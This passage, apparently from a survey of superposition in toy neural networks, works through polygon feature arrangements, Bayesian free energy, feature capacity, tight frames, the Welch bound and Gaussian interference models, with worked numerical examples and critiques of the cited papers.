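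In the table, going from six corners to seven adds 0.88 to the loss, less than the 1 added by dropping a feature. Going from seven to eight adds 1.02, so with eight very sparse features in a plane, a heptagon with one feature dropped is slightly better than an octagon. Beyond eight, Chen and colleagues checked every number of features up to 203 that is not a multiple of four and found no regular polygon with a corner for each feature that satisfied their equations. They conjecture that none exists for larger numbers of this kind, and that such critical points do exist for multiples of four.

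### Which polygon wins as data grow

Everything so far concerns the expected loss, as if the network had seen unlimited data. Chen and colleagues study finite samples using singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over weights and biases, here a standard normal for each, and updates it to a posterior distribution after seeing $N$ samples. Chen and colleagues ask which polygon holds most of the posterior probability at each $N$.

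Low loss gives a polygon an advantage, and so does occupying a lot of room in parameter space. The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures the second effect. At the simplest critical points, $\lambda$ is half the number of independent directions in which a small move raises the loss, so a smaller $\lambda$ means more room. With six features in two dimensions, the model has 18 parameters. Rotating a hexagon doesn't change the loss, but moving in any of the other 17 directions raises it, so $\lambda=8.5$. In a pentagon with the sixth feature switched off by a negative bias, small changes to that feature's two weights and bias also leave the loss unchanged. This leaves 14 directions that raise the loss, so $\lambda=7$.

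A dropped feature can also have a small positive bias. The best value is again $p/2$, which is $1/(2n)$ here because $p=1/n$. This bias lowers the loss but fixes three parameters that were free.

| Arrangement of six features | Mean loss | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth bias negative | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Pentagon, sixth bias $+1/12$ | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

The free energy combines the two effects. For polygon $\alpha$ it is approximately

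$$F_\alpha(N)\approx N L_\alpha+\lambda_\alpha\log N+c_\alpha,$$

and the posterior probability of the region around the polygon is proportional to $e^{-F_\alpha}$. Chen and colleagues approximate the constant $c_\alpha$ by half the sum of the squared parameters, the penalty that the normal prior places on large values. It is 3.62 for the pentagon and 6.38 for the hexagon. The first term grows fastest, so the hexagon must win eventually, but with few samples the other terms favour the pentagon. The free energies are equal when

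$$0.02055\,N=1.5\log N+2.75,$$

which gives $N\approx601$. Without the constants the answer would be about 445, so the prior has a considerable influence.

To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues drew weights from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its probability. They used ten datasets for each sample size and sorted the sampled networks by the number of corners in the outline of their arrows. The dominant shape changed from pentagon to hexagon between 600 and 700 samples. With four features, the square dominated at every sample size, as expected from its zero loss. The pentagon replaced the square as the dominant shape with five features.

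The agreement for six features is close only if the sampler used the same loss scale as the free energy formula. The probability model as printed multiplies the squared error by one half, but the loss in the formula lacks this factor. With the factor included, the equation gives a switch near 1,300 samples instead of 601. The method also works only over a limited range of sample sizes. Below about 400 samples, many of the sampled networks are far from any known polygon, and at 4,000 the random walks tend to get stuck near where they started.

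### Why training stops at the pentagon

Chen and colleagues then trained networks on six features with stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a small batch of samples. One set of runs used 1,000 samples and started close to a square. Another set of 400 runs started from weights drawn from the posterior at $N=100$. In both sets, the loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and the levels matched the losses of the critical points that Chen and colleagues had classified. Each drop came with a rise in the estimated learning coefficient. One observed sequence went from variants of the square to the pentagon with the sixth feature switched off, and then to the pentagon with a positive sixth bias.

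No run went from a pentagon to a hexagon, even though the hexagon dominates the posterior at 1,000 samples and has a clearly lower loss. Chen and colleagues suggest that the move is possible but rare because the two regions may be far apart or separated by a barrier. Their analysis of the critical points supports this. When the sixth bias is negative, small changes to the sixth feature's weights and bias don't affect the loss, so gradient descent has no gradient to follow to bring the feature back. When the bias is positive, the pentagon is a true local minimum apart from rotations, so any small change of shape raises the loss. The random walk used for sampling can accept a temporary increase in loss, unlike gradient descent, which mostly moves downhill.

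The Bayesian and training transitions therefore don't correspond one to one. Chen and colleagues propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: whenever training moves from one arrangement to another, the posterior also switches between those two arrangements at some sample size. Their free energy curves support this for most of the transitions they observed. For two transitions between variants of the square, the predicted switch occurs at such small sample sizes that the researchers call the evidence inconclusive.

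The hypothesis does not require the posterior and gradient descent to switch arrangements at the same sample size. By the formula above, the posterior starts to favor the pentagon with a positive sixth bias over the one with a negative bias at about 1,600 samples, but gradient descent moved from the negative bias to the positive one with 1,000. The free energy can help explain which arrangements training passes through and in what order, but it doesn't predict where a particular run will end.

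## Dividing a fixed capacity among features

Pairwise energies rank whole arrangements, but they don't show how much of the hidden layer each feature takes up. Scherlis and colleagues measure this with feature capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself:

$$C_i=\frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_{j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2}.$$

The sum includes $j=i$, so the numerator is also a term in the denominator and $C_i$ lies between 0 and 1. A feature at right angles to all the others has capacity 1, and any overlap lowers it. A feature with no direction has capacity 0 by convention. Each feature in an opposite pair has capacity $1/2$, each in the triangle has $1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14)=2/3$, and each in the regular pentagon has $2/5$. Elhage and colleagues call the same quantity dimensionality, and the features of their trained networks tended to cluster at values like these.

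Capacity also has a statistical meaning. If the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, then $C_i$ is the squared correlation between $x_i$ and the estimate of it given by the inner product of the hidden vector with $w_i$. This result applies only to that linear readout, before any ReLU. Shi and colleagues caution that capacity is a property of the encoder alone, and that it doesn't specify a decoder or measure reconstruction accuracy.

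### Why the capacities total at most m

Let $g_i$ be column $i$ of the Gram matrix $W^\top W$. The denominator of $C_i$ is $\|g_i\|^2$, and the numerator is the square of the $i$-th entry of $g_i$. All the columns lie in a subspace of dimension $r$, the rank of $W$, which is at most $m$. Let $\Pi$ be the matrix that projects onto this subspace and $e_i$ the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Projecting $e_i$ doesn't change its inner product with $g_i$, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

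$$C_i=\frac{(g_i\cdot \Pi e_i)^2}{\|g_i\|^2}\;\le\;\|\Pi e_i\|^2=\Pi_{ii}.$$

The diagonal entries of a projection matrix add up to the dimension of the subspace, so the capacities total at most $r$, and therefore at most $m$.

The upper bound $\Pi_{ii}$ is the leverage score of feature $i$, a quantity from regression analysis. In terms of the directions it equals

$$\ell_i=w_i^\top (WW^\top)^{+}\,w_i ,$$

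where the plus sign means the inverse, or the pseudoinverse if $W$ has less than full rank. The leverage score is also a squared correlation with $x_i$, this time for the best possible linear readout of the hidden vector. Capacity can't exceed it, because reading along $w_i$ is only one of the available readouts.

Two unit arrows in a plane, 60 degrees apart, show how capacity and leverage differ. Each arrow has capacity $1/(1+\tfrac14)=0.8$, since reading along it picks up some of the other. Each has leverage 1, because two arrows that aren't parallel form a basis and a linear decoder can recover both features exactly. If the arrows are only one degree apart, each still has leverage 1, but its capacity is just above $1/2$. Scherlis and colleagues consider the leverage score as an alternative definition of capacity. However, the scores sum to $m$ for every full-rank $W$, so their total can't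 distinguish efficient arrangements from inefficient ones, and a feature's score changes discontinuously when two directions merge.

### A loss that depends only on lengths and capacities

To find out how a network should divide its capacity, we need the loss as a function of the capacities. Scherlis and colleagues constructed a model in which such a function exists. The target is a single number, $y=\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i>0$ is the importance of feature $i$. The network adds up the squares of its $m$ hidden units and a bias:

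$$\hat y=\|Wx\|^2+b .$$

The task is to imitate $n$ squaring operations with fewer than $n$ squaring units, which is computation rather than compression. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

The error is a sum of terms $(\|w_i\|^2-v_i)\,x_i^2$ and $(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_ix_j$, plus the bias, which at its best value cancels the average. The remaining terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add. Let $\kappa$ be the kurtosis, here the average of $x_i^4$. The variance of $x_i^2$ is $\kappa-1$ and the variance of $x_ix_j$ is 1, which gives

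$$L=(\kappa-1)\sum_i(\|w_i\|^2-v_i)^2+2\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2 .$$

These are nearly the same two sums as in the linear autoencoder, but sparsity now changes their relative weight. If a feature fires with probability $p$ and is uniform over an interval centred on zero when active, then $\kappa=9/(5p)$. Sparser data make $\kappa$ larger, so overlaps are penalized less relative to wrong lengths. At $\kappa=3$, the value for a normal distribution, the sums have equal weight and the best network keeps the $m$ most important features, as in principal component analysis.

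Write $a_i=\|w_i\|^2$. By the definition of capacity, the squared overlaps of feature $i$ with all other features add up to $a_i^2(1/C_i-1)$, so

$$L=\sum_i\Big[(\kappa-1)(a_i-v_i)^2+2a_i^2\Big(\frac1{C_i}-1\Big)\Big].$$

Each feature now has a term of its own, and the terms affect each other only through the limit on total capacity. For a given capacity the best squared length is $a_i=(\kappa-1)v_iC_i/(2+(\kappa-3)C_i)$, which leaves a loss of

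$$L_i(C_i)=\frac{2(\kappa-1)\,v_i^2\,(1-C_i)}{2+(\kappa-3)C_i}.$$

This falls from $(\kappa-1)v_i^2$ for a dropped feature to zero for a feature with a whole dimension. The marginal return is the rate at which extra capacity lowers the loss:

$$-\frac{dL_i}{dC_i}=\frac{2(\kappa-1)^2v_i^2}{\big(2+(\kappa-3)C_i\big)^2}=2\Big(\frac{a_i}{C_i}\Big)^2 .$$

### Equal returns and three regimes

If two partly represented features had different marginal returns, the network could lower its loss by moving a little capacity from the feature with the lower return to the one with the higher. At the minimum, all partly represented features therefore have the same return. A feature with a whole dimension may have a higher return, because it can't take any more capacity, and a dropped feature may have a lower one, because it has none to lose. This rule doesn't depend on squared activations. Scherlis and colleagues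 derive it by assuming that extra capacity never raises the loss and that each allocation within the limits can be achieved by some $W$.

In the quadratic model, equal returns mean that $a_i/C_i$ has a common value $\lambda$ for all partly represented features. For $\kappa>3$, solving for the capacity gives

$$C_i=\frac{(\kappa-1)\,v_i/\lambda-2}{\kappa-3},$$

cut off at 0 and 1, with $\lambda$ chosen so that the capacities total $m$. A feature has a whole dimension if $v_i\ge\lambda$ and none if $v_i\le 2\lambda/(\kappa-1)$. Between these limits it has a share, which grows linearly with its importance. The most important feature that shares can be up to $(\kappa-1)/2$ times as important as the least important one. At $p=0.05$, where $\kappa=36$, this factor is 17.5.

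Scherlis and colleagues also work out the case in which one feature has importance $V$ and the others have importance 1. The odd feature has a whole dimension if

$$V\ge\frac{(\kappa-1)(n-1)}{(\kappa-3)(m-1)+2(n-1)}$$

and none if

$$V\le\frac{2(n-1)}{(\kappa-3)m+2(n-1)}.$$

With six features, three dimensions and $p=0.05$, these limits are about 2.3 and 0.09. As the data get sparser, the lower limit goes to zero, so the network eventually represents even a feature of very little importance. The upper limit only rises to $(n-1)/(m-1)$, here 2.5, so a feature whose importance is above that value has its own dimension at any sparsity.

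### Efficient matrices come in blocks

So far the calculation has treated lengths and capacities as free choices, but they must come from a matrix $W$. Scherlis and colleagues call a matrix efficient if its capacities sum to $m$, and they determine the form of every such matrix.

In the proof of the capacity limit, equality requires $g_i$ to be parallel to $\Pi e_i$ for every feature that has a direction, so $g_i=\mu_i\Pi e_i$ for some $\mu_i$. Entry $j$ of this equation is $w_i\cdot w_j=\mu_i\Pi_{ij}$. Both $w_i\cdot w_j$ and $\Pi_{ij}$ are symmetric in $i$ and $j$, so two features with different values of $\mu$ must be perpendicular. Features with the same $\mu$ form a tight frame in the subspace they span. The columns of an efficient matrix therefore form tight frames in perpendicular subspaces, and any such set of frames that fills the $m$ dimensions is efficient. Within each frame, $a_i=\mu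 C_i$, so a feature's capacity is proportional to its squared length.

The quadratic model requires the same proportion, since $a_i=\lambda C_i$ for every feature that shares. A tight frame exists for every list of capacities between 0 and 1 whose sum is the dimension of the space. The proof builds large frames from smaller ones by appending a column of zeros to a suitable matrix and rotating that column and an existing one into each other, which splits the existing column's squared length between them in any desired ratio. If no two capacities are small enough to have come from such a split, the same construction works on the complementary list $1-C_i$. The allocation above is therefore the true minimum over all $W$. At this minimum, the features with whole dimensions have perpendicular directions with $a_i=v_i$, and all the features that share form one large block.

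### An example with three features

Suppose a network has two dimensions for three features with importances 1.25, 1 and 0.5, and start with $p=0.2$, where $\kappa=9$. If the network represents only the first two features, the marginal return on capacity is 2 for feature 2 and 8 for feature 3, so capacity should move from feature 2 to feature 3. Their returns are equal, at 2.88, when feature 2 has $7/9$ of a dimension and feature 3 has $2/9$. Feature 1 keeps its full dimension because its return there is 3.125, which is above 2.88. The loss is 1.47, compared with 2 for dropping feature 3.

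| Firing probability | Kurtosis | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 or more | 5 or less | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| approaching 0 | growing without limit | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.36 |

Feature 3 enters when $p$ falls below 0.36, and feature 1 starts to share capacity when $p$ falls below about 0.164. Between these thresholds, one arrow has its own axis and the other two share the second axis. Those two may point in the same or opposite directions, because the loss contains only squared overlaps.

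Below it, three arrows of unequal length form one tight frame. At $p=0.1$, the lines through features 1 and 2 meet at 83 degrees, those through 1 and 3 at 71 degrees, and those through 2 and 3 at 26 degrees. Three arrows in a plane can form a tight frame only if their squared lengths can be the sides of a triangle. The squared lengths are proportional to the capacities, which total 2, so this condition means that no capacity exceeds 1.

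### When returns increase

Equalizing returns minimizes the loss only if returns diminish, which makes each $L_i$ a convex function of its capacity. In the quadratic model this holds for $\kappa>3$, or $p<0.6$ with the uniform distribution above. For $\kappa<3$ returns increase, so adding capacity to a feature reduces the loss more if the feature already has some. The best allocation then gives whole dimensions to the $m$ most important features and nothing to the rest. Returns can still be equal at an allocation that is not a minimum. For example, with two features of importance 1, one dimension and $p=1$, an equal split equalizes returns and has a loss of 1.14, whereas dropping one feature has a loss of 0.8.

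At $\kappa=3$ the returns are constant. If all features are equally important, every efficient matrix has the same loss, provided its lengths match its capacities. Scherlis and colleagues compare this to a critical point in physics, where a line of abrupt changes ends. For denser data, a feature's capacity jumps from zero to a whole dimension as its importance passes that of the others, while for sparser data it rises continuously. They call the analogy loose because the marginal return has kinks at the edges of the sharing region that typical physical systems lack.

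Their trained networks with six features and three hidden units reproduced the calculated diagram. The diagram kept its general shape when they replaced squaring with ReLU or GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, in both the target and the network. In the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, a feature's capacity stayed near $1/2$ over a large range of importance and sparsity instead of changing steadily.

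### Why ReLU outputs break the rule

Lengths and capacities determine the loss in the quadratic model but not with ReLU outputs, because capacity depends on squared overlaps, while the ReLU treats positive and negative overlaps differently. For example, reversing one arrow in the triangle of unit arrows leaves all three capacities at $2/3$ and the frame tight, but changes two of the overlaps from $-1/2$ to $+1/2$. The pairwise energy at zero bias rises from 0 to 1, an increase as large as the loss from dropping a feature.

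An alternative is to minimise the loss of the best arrangement for each list of capacities. For three very sparse features in a plane, this function is zero to first order over a range of allocations, because there is no first-order loss when the features' unit arrows are all at least 90 degrees apart. With separations of 90, 120 and 150 degrees, the capacities total only 1.87. The first-order returns are zero at such points, so the rule doesn't determine which allocation to use, and using the full capacity wouldn't reduce the network's loss to first order.

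Convexity can fail too. With two features in one dimension, where feature 2 is rare and unimportant, the best length for feature 2 jumped from 0 to about 0.59 as the data got sparser. Its capacity at length $t$ is $t^2/(1+t^2)$, so its best capacity jumps from 0 to about 0.26, with a barrier of higher loss in between. The loss has zero slope at the top of the barrier, so solving only for balanced returns could give a local maximum of the loss instead of a minimum.

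The plateau at $1/2$ has a similar origin. An opposite pair of unit arrows has no first-order loss, whatever the importances of its two features, so a moderate change in importance does little to favor a different arrangement. Three opposite pairs hold six features at a loss of order $p^2$. Giving one feature its own dimension leaves five features for two dimensions, which produces a loss of order $p$. The privileged feature's importance must therefore be of order $1/p$ for this arrangement to have the lower loss. Scherlis and colleagues found that a feature in the autoencoder could share a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other.

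They attribute the difference between the models to block size. A single large block can divide capacity in any proportion, but it ties the length of each arrow to its capacity. Many small blocks restrict the division, because the capacities in each block must add up to a whole number, but each block can have its own scale. The quadratic loss already requires lengths in proportion to capacity, so using one large block adds no further restriction. The autoencoder seems to benefit more from free lengths, which would favour small blocks such as opposite pairs.

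Capacity also does not account for the data. In Guo and colleagues' formula, the penalty for adding an opposite partner is proportional to the probability that the two features fire together. Two features that never fire together can therefore share a dimension without penalty, yet each still has a capacity of $1/2$.

### Capacity as length divided by crowding

*Spectral Superposition* approaches the same quantity through the $m$ by $m$ matrix $F=WW^\top$, called the frame operator. Unlike the Gram matrix, it doesn't change when one renumbers the features. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the hidden layer, and each eigenvalue is the total squared projection of all the features onto its direction, in effect a measure of how crowded that direction is. Since $w_i^\top F w_i$ equals the sum of squared overlaps in the definition of capacity,

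$$C_i=\frac{\|w_i\|^2}{\rho_i},\qquad \rho_i=\frac{w_i^\top F w_i}{\|w_i\|^2}.$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is a Rayleigh quotient, an average of the eigenvalues in which each is weighted by the share of $w_i$'s squared length that lies in its eigenspace. A feature has high capacity if its vector $w_i$ is long and points in uncrowded directions.

The paper's example has five features in three dimensions: a triangle of unit arrows in the horizontal plane and an opposite pair along the vertical axis. The frame operator is diagonal with entries $3/2$, $3/2$ and $2$. Each triangle arrow lies in the plane, so its Rayleigh quotient is $3/2$ and its capacity is $2/3$. Each arrow in the pair has Rayleigh quotient $2$ and capacity $1/2$. The capacities sum to $3\cdot\tfrac23+2\cdot\tfrac12=3$, the number of dimensions.

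The paper's theorem about full capacity applies when the capacities total $m$, and its perpendicular subspaces are the eigenspaces of $F$. Using the weights from the Rayleigh quotient, write $\langle\lambda\rangle_i$ for the average eigenvalue and $\langle 1/\lambda\rangle_i$ for the average reciprocal. Then $C_i=\|w_i\|^2/\langle\lambda\rangle_i$ and $\ell_i=\|w_i\|^2\langle1/\lambda\rangle_i$, so

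$$\frac{C_i}{\ell_i}=\frac{1}{\langle\lambda\rangle_i\,\langle1/\lambda\rangle_i}\le 1,$$

with equality only if all the eigenvalues that carry weight are the same. The leverage scores total $m$. If the capacities do too, each capacity must equal its leverage score, and each $w_i$ must lie in one eigenspace. Different eigenspaces of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular, and on each one $F$ multiplies every vector by the same number, so the features there form a tight frame.

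The proof is sound apart from a misprint in one line, which divides by the average reciprocal instead of the average eigenvalue. The theorem also needs to exclude features with no direction, because they lie in no eigenspace with a positive eigenvalue. Scherlis and colleagues had already proved the equivalent statement about blocks, but *Spectral Superposition* does not cite it.

The assumption is strong and concerns only the matrix. The theorem doesn't involve the ReLU, the sparsity of the data or the loss, so it can't establish that training leads to a full total. Its groups can also be coarser than the visible shapes. Shrinking the opposite pair in the example until each arrow has squared length $3/4$ makes all three eigenvalues $3/2$. The theorem then puts the five features in one group, although the triangle and the pair are still perpendicular. Likewise, $m$ perpendicular opposite pairs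 of unit arrows form a single group of $2m$ features.

Another theorem shows that, for tight frames with enough symmetry, gradient descent leaves the eigenspaces of the Gram matrix unchanged. The proof doesn't show that nearby weights move toward such frames.

### How full trained networks are

*Spectral Superposition* supports the assumption with 3,200 training runs using $n=1024$, equal importances, widths from 16 to 512 and firing probabilities from 1 down to 0.01. The capacities totalled approximately $m$, with a slight shortfall for sparse data. The paper also tested whether capacity is proportional to squared length within each group, as the theorem predicts. The relation held more tightly for dense data than for sparse data, which left some features spread over several eigenspaces.

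The totals only come close to $m$, so the exact theorem doesn't strictly apply, but the paper gives bounds for this case. The shortfall $m-\sum_iC_i$ equals the sum of the gaps $\ell_i-C_i$. If the total reaches 99 per cent of $m$, features whose capacity is at least 10 per cent below their leverage account for no more than a tenth of the total leverage. But a small gap constrains the geometry only weakly. If a feature has components in several eigenspaces whose eigenvalues all lie within 10 per cent of a central value, its capacity is still at most 1 per cent below its leverage.

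A nearly full total can even arise without training. For unit arrows in random directions, the average squared overlap is $1/m$, so the capacities total about

$$\frac{nm}{n+m-1}.$$

With 1024 features, this is already 98.6 per cent of $m$ at width 16, but only 67 per cent at width 512. A total close to $m$ is therefore informative for the experiment's wide networks but nearly uninformative for its narrow ones.

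## Random feature directions and interference as Gaussian noise

Random directions come close to filling the available capacity because two random unit vectors in $m$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of $1/m$. If we rotate the space so that one vector points along the first axis, the overlap is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's $m$ coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each averages $1/m$. The overlap averages zero because positive and negative values are equally likely.

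This average lets us estimate interference without knowing the arrangement. Give every feature a random unit direction. The interference on feature $i$ is

$$\eta_i=\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j .$$

Averaged over the choice of directions, the terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add. An active feature of strength $v$ contributes $v^2/m$ and an inactive one contributes nothing. With about $k$ features active,

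$$\mathrm{Var}(\eta_i)\approx\frac{k\,\langle v^2\rangle}{m},$$

where $\langle v^2\rangle$ is the mean squared strength of an active feature. This is $k/(3m)$ for strengths uniform between 0 and 1, and $k/m$ for features that are always 0 or 1. The total number of features doesn't appear, because silent features don't interfere.

When $m$ is large, one coordinate of a random unit vector is close to normally distributed, so Gaussian noise is a natural model for $\eta_i$. Guo and colleagues use this model with the same noise distribution for every feature, which physicists call a mean-field approximation. They replace $1/m$ with the smallest average squared overlap that the stored vectors can have, given by the Welch bound.

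### One readout in numbers

Suppose there are $n=10{,}000$ features in $m=1000$ dimensions, with exactly $k=20$ features active, each at strength 1. We read a feature by taking the inner product of its direction with the hidden vector, and we count the feature as active if the result exceeds one half.

For an inactive feature, the result is pure noise with standard deviation $\sqrt{20/1000}\approx0.141$. The threshold is 3.54 standard deviations away, and a Gaussian variable exceeds that with probability 0.0002. There are 9,980 inactive features, so a typical input produces about two false positives. For an active feature, the result is 1 plus noise from the other 19 active features, and it falls below the threshold with probability 0.00014. With 20 active features, the readout misses an active feature in about one of every 350 inputs.

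False positives are much more common than misses, so a higher threshold gives fewer errors overall. At a threshold of 0.62, the two are about equally common and total about 0.12 errors per input.

With the threshold at one half, the chance of a false positive is roughly $e^{-m/(8k)}$, so the expected number among $n$ features drops below one when $m$ exceeds about $8k\log n$. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) has the same constant in its condition for reading $k$ active features out of $n$ random Gaussian directions. The width must be at least $(8+\varepsilon)k\log n$ for some $\varepsilon > 0$ to meet that condition. In the example, $8k\log n$ is about 1,470, and the Gaussian estimate at that width is 0.09 false positives per input.

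### The Welch bound

A careful arrangement can have smaller overlaps than a random one, but the Welch bound limits how much smaller. Let $G=W^\top W$ be the Gram matrix of $n$ unit vectors. Its trace is $n$. Its rank is at most $m$, so it has at most $m$ nonzero eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$n^2=\Big(\sum_{a=1}^m\lambda_a\Big)^2\le m\sum_{a=1}^m\lambda_a^2=m\,\mathrm{tr}(G^2).$$

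The trace of $G^2$ is the sum of all squared entries of $G$. The diagonal contributes $n$ and the rest is the total squared overlap, which is therefore at least $n^2/m-n$. Dividing by the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs gives

$$\text{average of }(w_i\cdot w_j)^2\;\ge\;\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)} .$$

Equality holds when all $m$ eigenvalues are $n/m$, which is the condition for a tight frame. The largest squared overlap is at least the average, so it has the same lower bound, and it attains the bound only if all the overlaps also have the same size. Sets of vectors that attain it are called equiangular tight frames. One example is the set of six unit vectors along the lines through opposite corners of an icosahedron. Every pair overlaps by $\pm1/\sqrt5$, so the squared overlap is $1/5$, which equals the bound for six vectors in three dimensions. For random vectors it is $1/3$ on average. An equiangular tight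 frame in $m$ dimensions has at most $m(m+1)/2$ vectors, which is six for $m=3$.

The Welch value is $(n-m)/(n-1)$ times the random value. Using it halves the noise variance when there are twice as many features as dimensions, but reduces it by only 1 per cent when there are a hundred times as many. In the worked example the reduction is 10 per cent. If the noise stays Gaussian, even that halves the number of false positives, from about 2.0 to 1.0 per input, because the threshold is far out in the tail.

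### The eigenvalues of a random arrangement

Random vectors miss the Welch bound because the nonzero eigenvalues of their Gram matrix $G$ are unequal. The frame operator $F=WW^\top$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues. In a tight frame they all equal $c=n/m$, but for random vectors in a large space they follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. The lecture notes *Random matrix theory* (Baron, 2026) derive this law both by combinatorial counting and with the cavity method, which removes one component of a large system and calculates how the rest responds.

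Removing one feature at a time gives a short version of the derivation. Define

$$g(z)=\frac1m\,\mathrm{tr}\,(z-F)^{-1},$$

whose imaginary part near the real axis gives the density of eigenvalues. Let $F_{-i}$ be the frame operator without feature $i$. Since $w_i$ is random and independent of $F_{-i}$, the number $w_i^\top(z-F_{-i})^{-1}w_i$ is close to $g(z)$ when $m$ is large. Putting the feature back changes the matrix by a single rank-one term, and the standard formula for such a change gives $w_i^\top(z-F)^{-1}w_i\approx g/(1-g)$. Summed over all $n$ features, the left-hand side is the trace of $F(z-F)^{-1}$, which equals $m(zg-1)$. Therefore

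$$zg-1=\frac{c\,g}{1-g}.$$

This is a quadratic equation for $g$, and its solution gives the density

$$\rho(\lambda)=\frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)}}{2\pi\lambda},\qquad \lambda_\pm=(\sqrt c\pm1)^2 .$$

With ten features per dimension, the eigenvalues of a tight frame all equal 10, whereas those for random directions run from about 4.7 to 17.3. Their variance is $c$, which adds $mc=n$ to the trace of $G^2$. This cancels the $-n$ in the Welch bound and raises the average squared overlap back to about $1/m$.

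How much the uneven spectrum increases interference depends on the decoder. The toy model reads each feature along its own direction, so it has the full random interference. Another linear decoder could read feature $i$ along $F^{-1}w_i$, which gives less weight to crowded directions, and rescale the result so that the feature's own output is correct. Its total squared crosstalk on feature $i$ is $1/\ell_i-1$, where $\ell_i$ is the leverage score. By the same removal argument, random directions all have leverage close to $m/n$, so the average squared crosstalk is very nearly the Welch value. In the worked example, this decoder would halve the false positives without changing the feature directions, but a network with tied weights can't use it.

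### A floor for every linear decoder

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, show that no linear decoder with unit gain can have mean squared crosstalk below the Welch value. Let $R$ be any $n$ by $m$ readout matrix with unit gain, meaning that the diagonal entries of $M=RW$ are all 1. Then $M$ has trace $n$ and rank at most $m$. The inequality $(\operatorname{tr} M)^2 \le \operatorname{rank}(M)\,\|M\|_F^2$ holds even if $M$ isn't symmetric, so the off-diagonal entries of $M$ have a mean square of at least $(n-m)/(m(n-1))$. Without the unit-gain condition, a decoder could reduce its crosstalk to almost nothing by shrinking every output. The revision corrects three formal statements from the paper's first version, titled *Linear-Readout Floors and Threshold Recovery for Computation in Superposition*, but the floor is not one of them.

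For $k$ active features of strength 1, chosen at random, the average squared error per output is at least

$$\frac{k(n-k)(n-m)}{n\,m\,(n-1)},$$

which is about $k/m$ when $n$ is much larger than $m$ and $k$. In the worked example this is 0.018 per output, or 180 over all 10,000 outputs. A decoder that always outputs zero has a total squared error of only 20. A unit-gain linear readout is therefore a bad reconstruction by this measure, yet with a threshold the same kind of readout classifies all but about one of the 10,000 features correctly. Borobia and colleagues also prove that, for sufficiently sparse inputs, thresholding recovers the exact set of active features with high probability even though the linear error remains.

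Crosstalk near the floor does not show that a trained network has found an efficient arrangement, because random directions are near the floor too. Borobia and colleagues measured crosstalk using the best unit-gain linear decoder for each set of directions. Seven sets of random directions had crosstalk between 1.0000 and 1.0005 times the floor. They also measured 40 published weight matrices, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders, which decompose a language model's activations into many sparsely active directions. All 40 were further from the floor than random matrices of the same shape, with crosstalk from 1.0055 to 1.2018 times the floor. Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of one language model had crosstalk at most 1.0065 times the floor, and in all ten layers tested they were closer to it than those trained on the real model. The excess therefore seems to come from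 what the language model has learned, though the evidence is from a single pair of models.

Training on squared error, the toy model's loss, doesn't necessarily reach the floor either. On a related task, in which small networks computed more features than they had neurons, training on squared error gave ratios between 18.6 and 32.3, while training on the fourth power of the error gave 1.0002. Squared error can stay low when a few features have large errors, as long as the others have small ones, whereas the fourth power penalises large errors much more heavily.

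### Where the Gaussian model fails

The noise variance depends only on squared overlaps, so very different arrangements can have the same variance. When $2m$ features are arranged in opposite pairs, with the pairs perpendicular to each other, the average squared overlap is the Welch minimum, and the ReLU removes all the interference on inactive features. Reversing one direction in each pair leaves the squared overlaps unchanged, but each feature then has an exact duplicate, and no decoder can tell which of the two is active. Borobia and colleagues use such duplicates to show that an arrangement can reach the Welch minimum exactly and still be useless for identifying features.

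Having few active features causes trouble even with random directions. For a given input, the noise is nearly Gaussian with variance $\sum_j x_j^2/m$, but that variance changes from input to input. Pooled over inputs, the noise has heavier tails than a normal distribution. For strengths uniform between 0 and 1 and small $p$, its kurtosis is

$$3+\frac{27}{5k},$$

compared with 3 for a normal distribution. That is 3.27 at $k=20$ and 8.4 at $k=1$, where 37 per cent of inputs have no active features and so no noise at all. In the worked example, letting the number of active features vary around 20, as it does in the toy model, raises the false positives from 2.0 to about 3.6 per input.

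Correlations between features make the tails even heavier. If features fire together in groups of five, 20 active features act as only four independent sources of noise. With random directions, the average variance stays the same, but the correction to the kurtosis is five times as large. In a fixed arrangement, the average variance can also change, because the overlaps with features that fire together may add up or cancel. The error of a unit-gain linear readout depends on the data only through the average products $\langle x_jx_l\rangle$, so Borobia and colleagues can compute it exactly for correlated features without assuming Gaussian noise.

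These departures matter because a ReLU with a negative bias lets through only the upper tail. With a bias three standard deviations below zero, Gaussian noise leaks a mean square of only 0.0002 times its variance into each inactive output. Raising the kurtosis from 3 to 3.27 at the same variance more than doubles this leak.

### From overlaps to scaling laws

Liu and colleagues use the $1/m$ rule to explain neural scaling laws, the finding that a language model's loss falls roughly as a power of its size. In most of their toy models, feature $i$ fires with probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, and one feature is active on average. They control superposition through a term in the training rule. Shrinking all the feature vectors produces weak superposition, where only the most common features keep a vector, while pulling each vector's length toward 1 produces strong superposition, where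 every feature has a vector.

In the weak regime, nearly all the loss comes from ignored features. If the network stores the $m$ most common ones, the loss is proportional to

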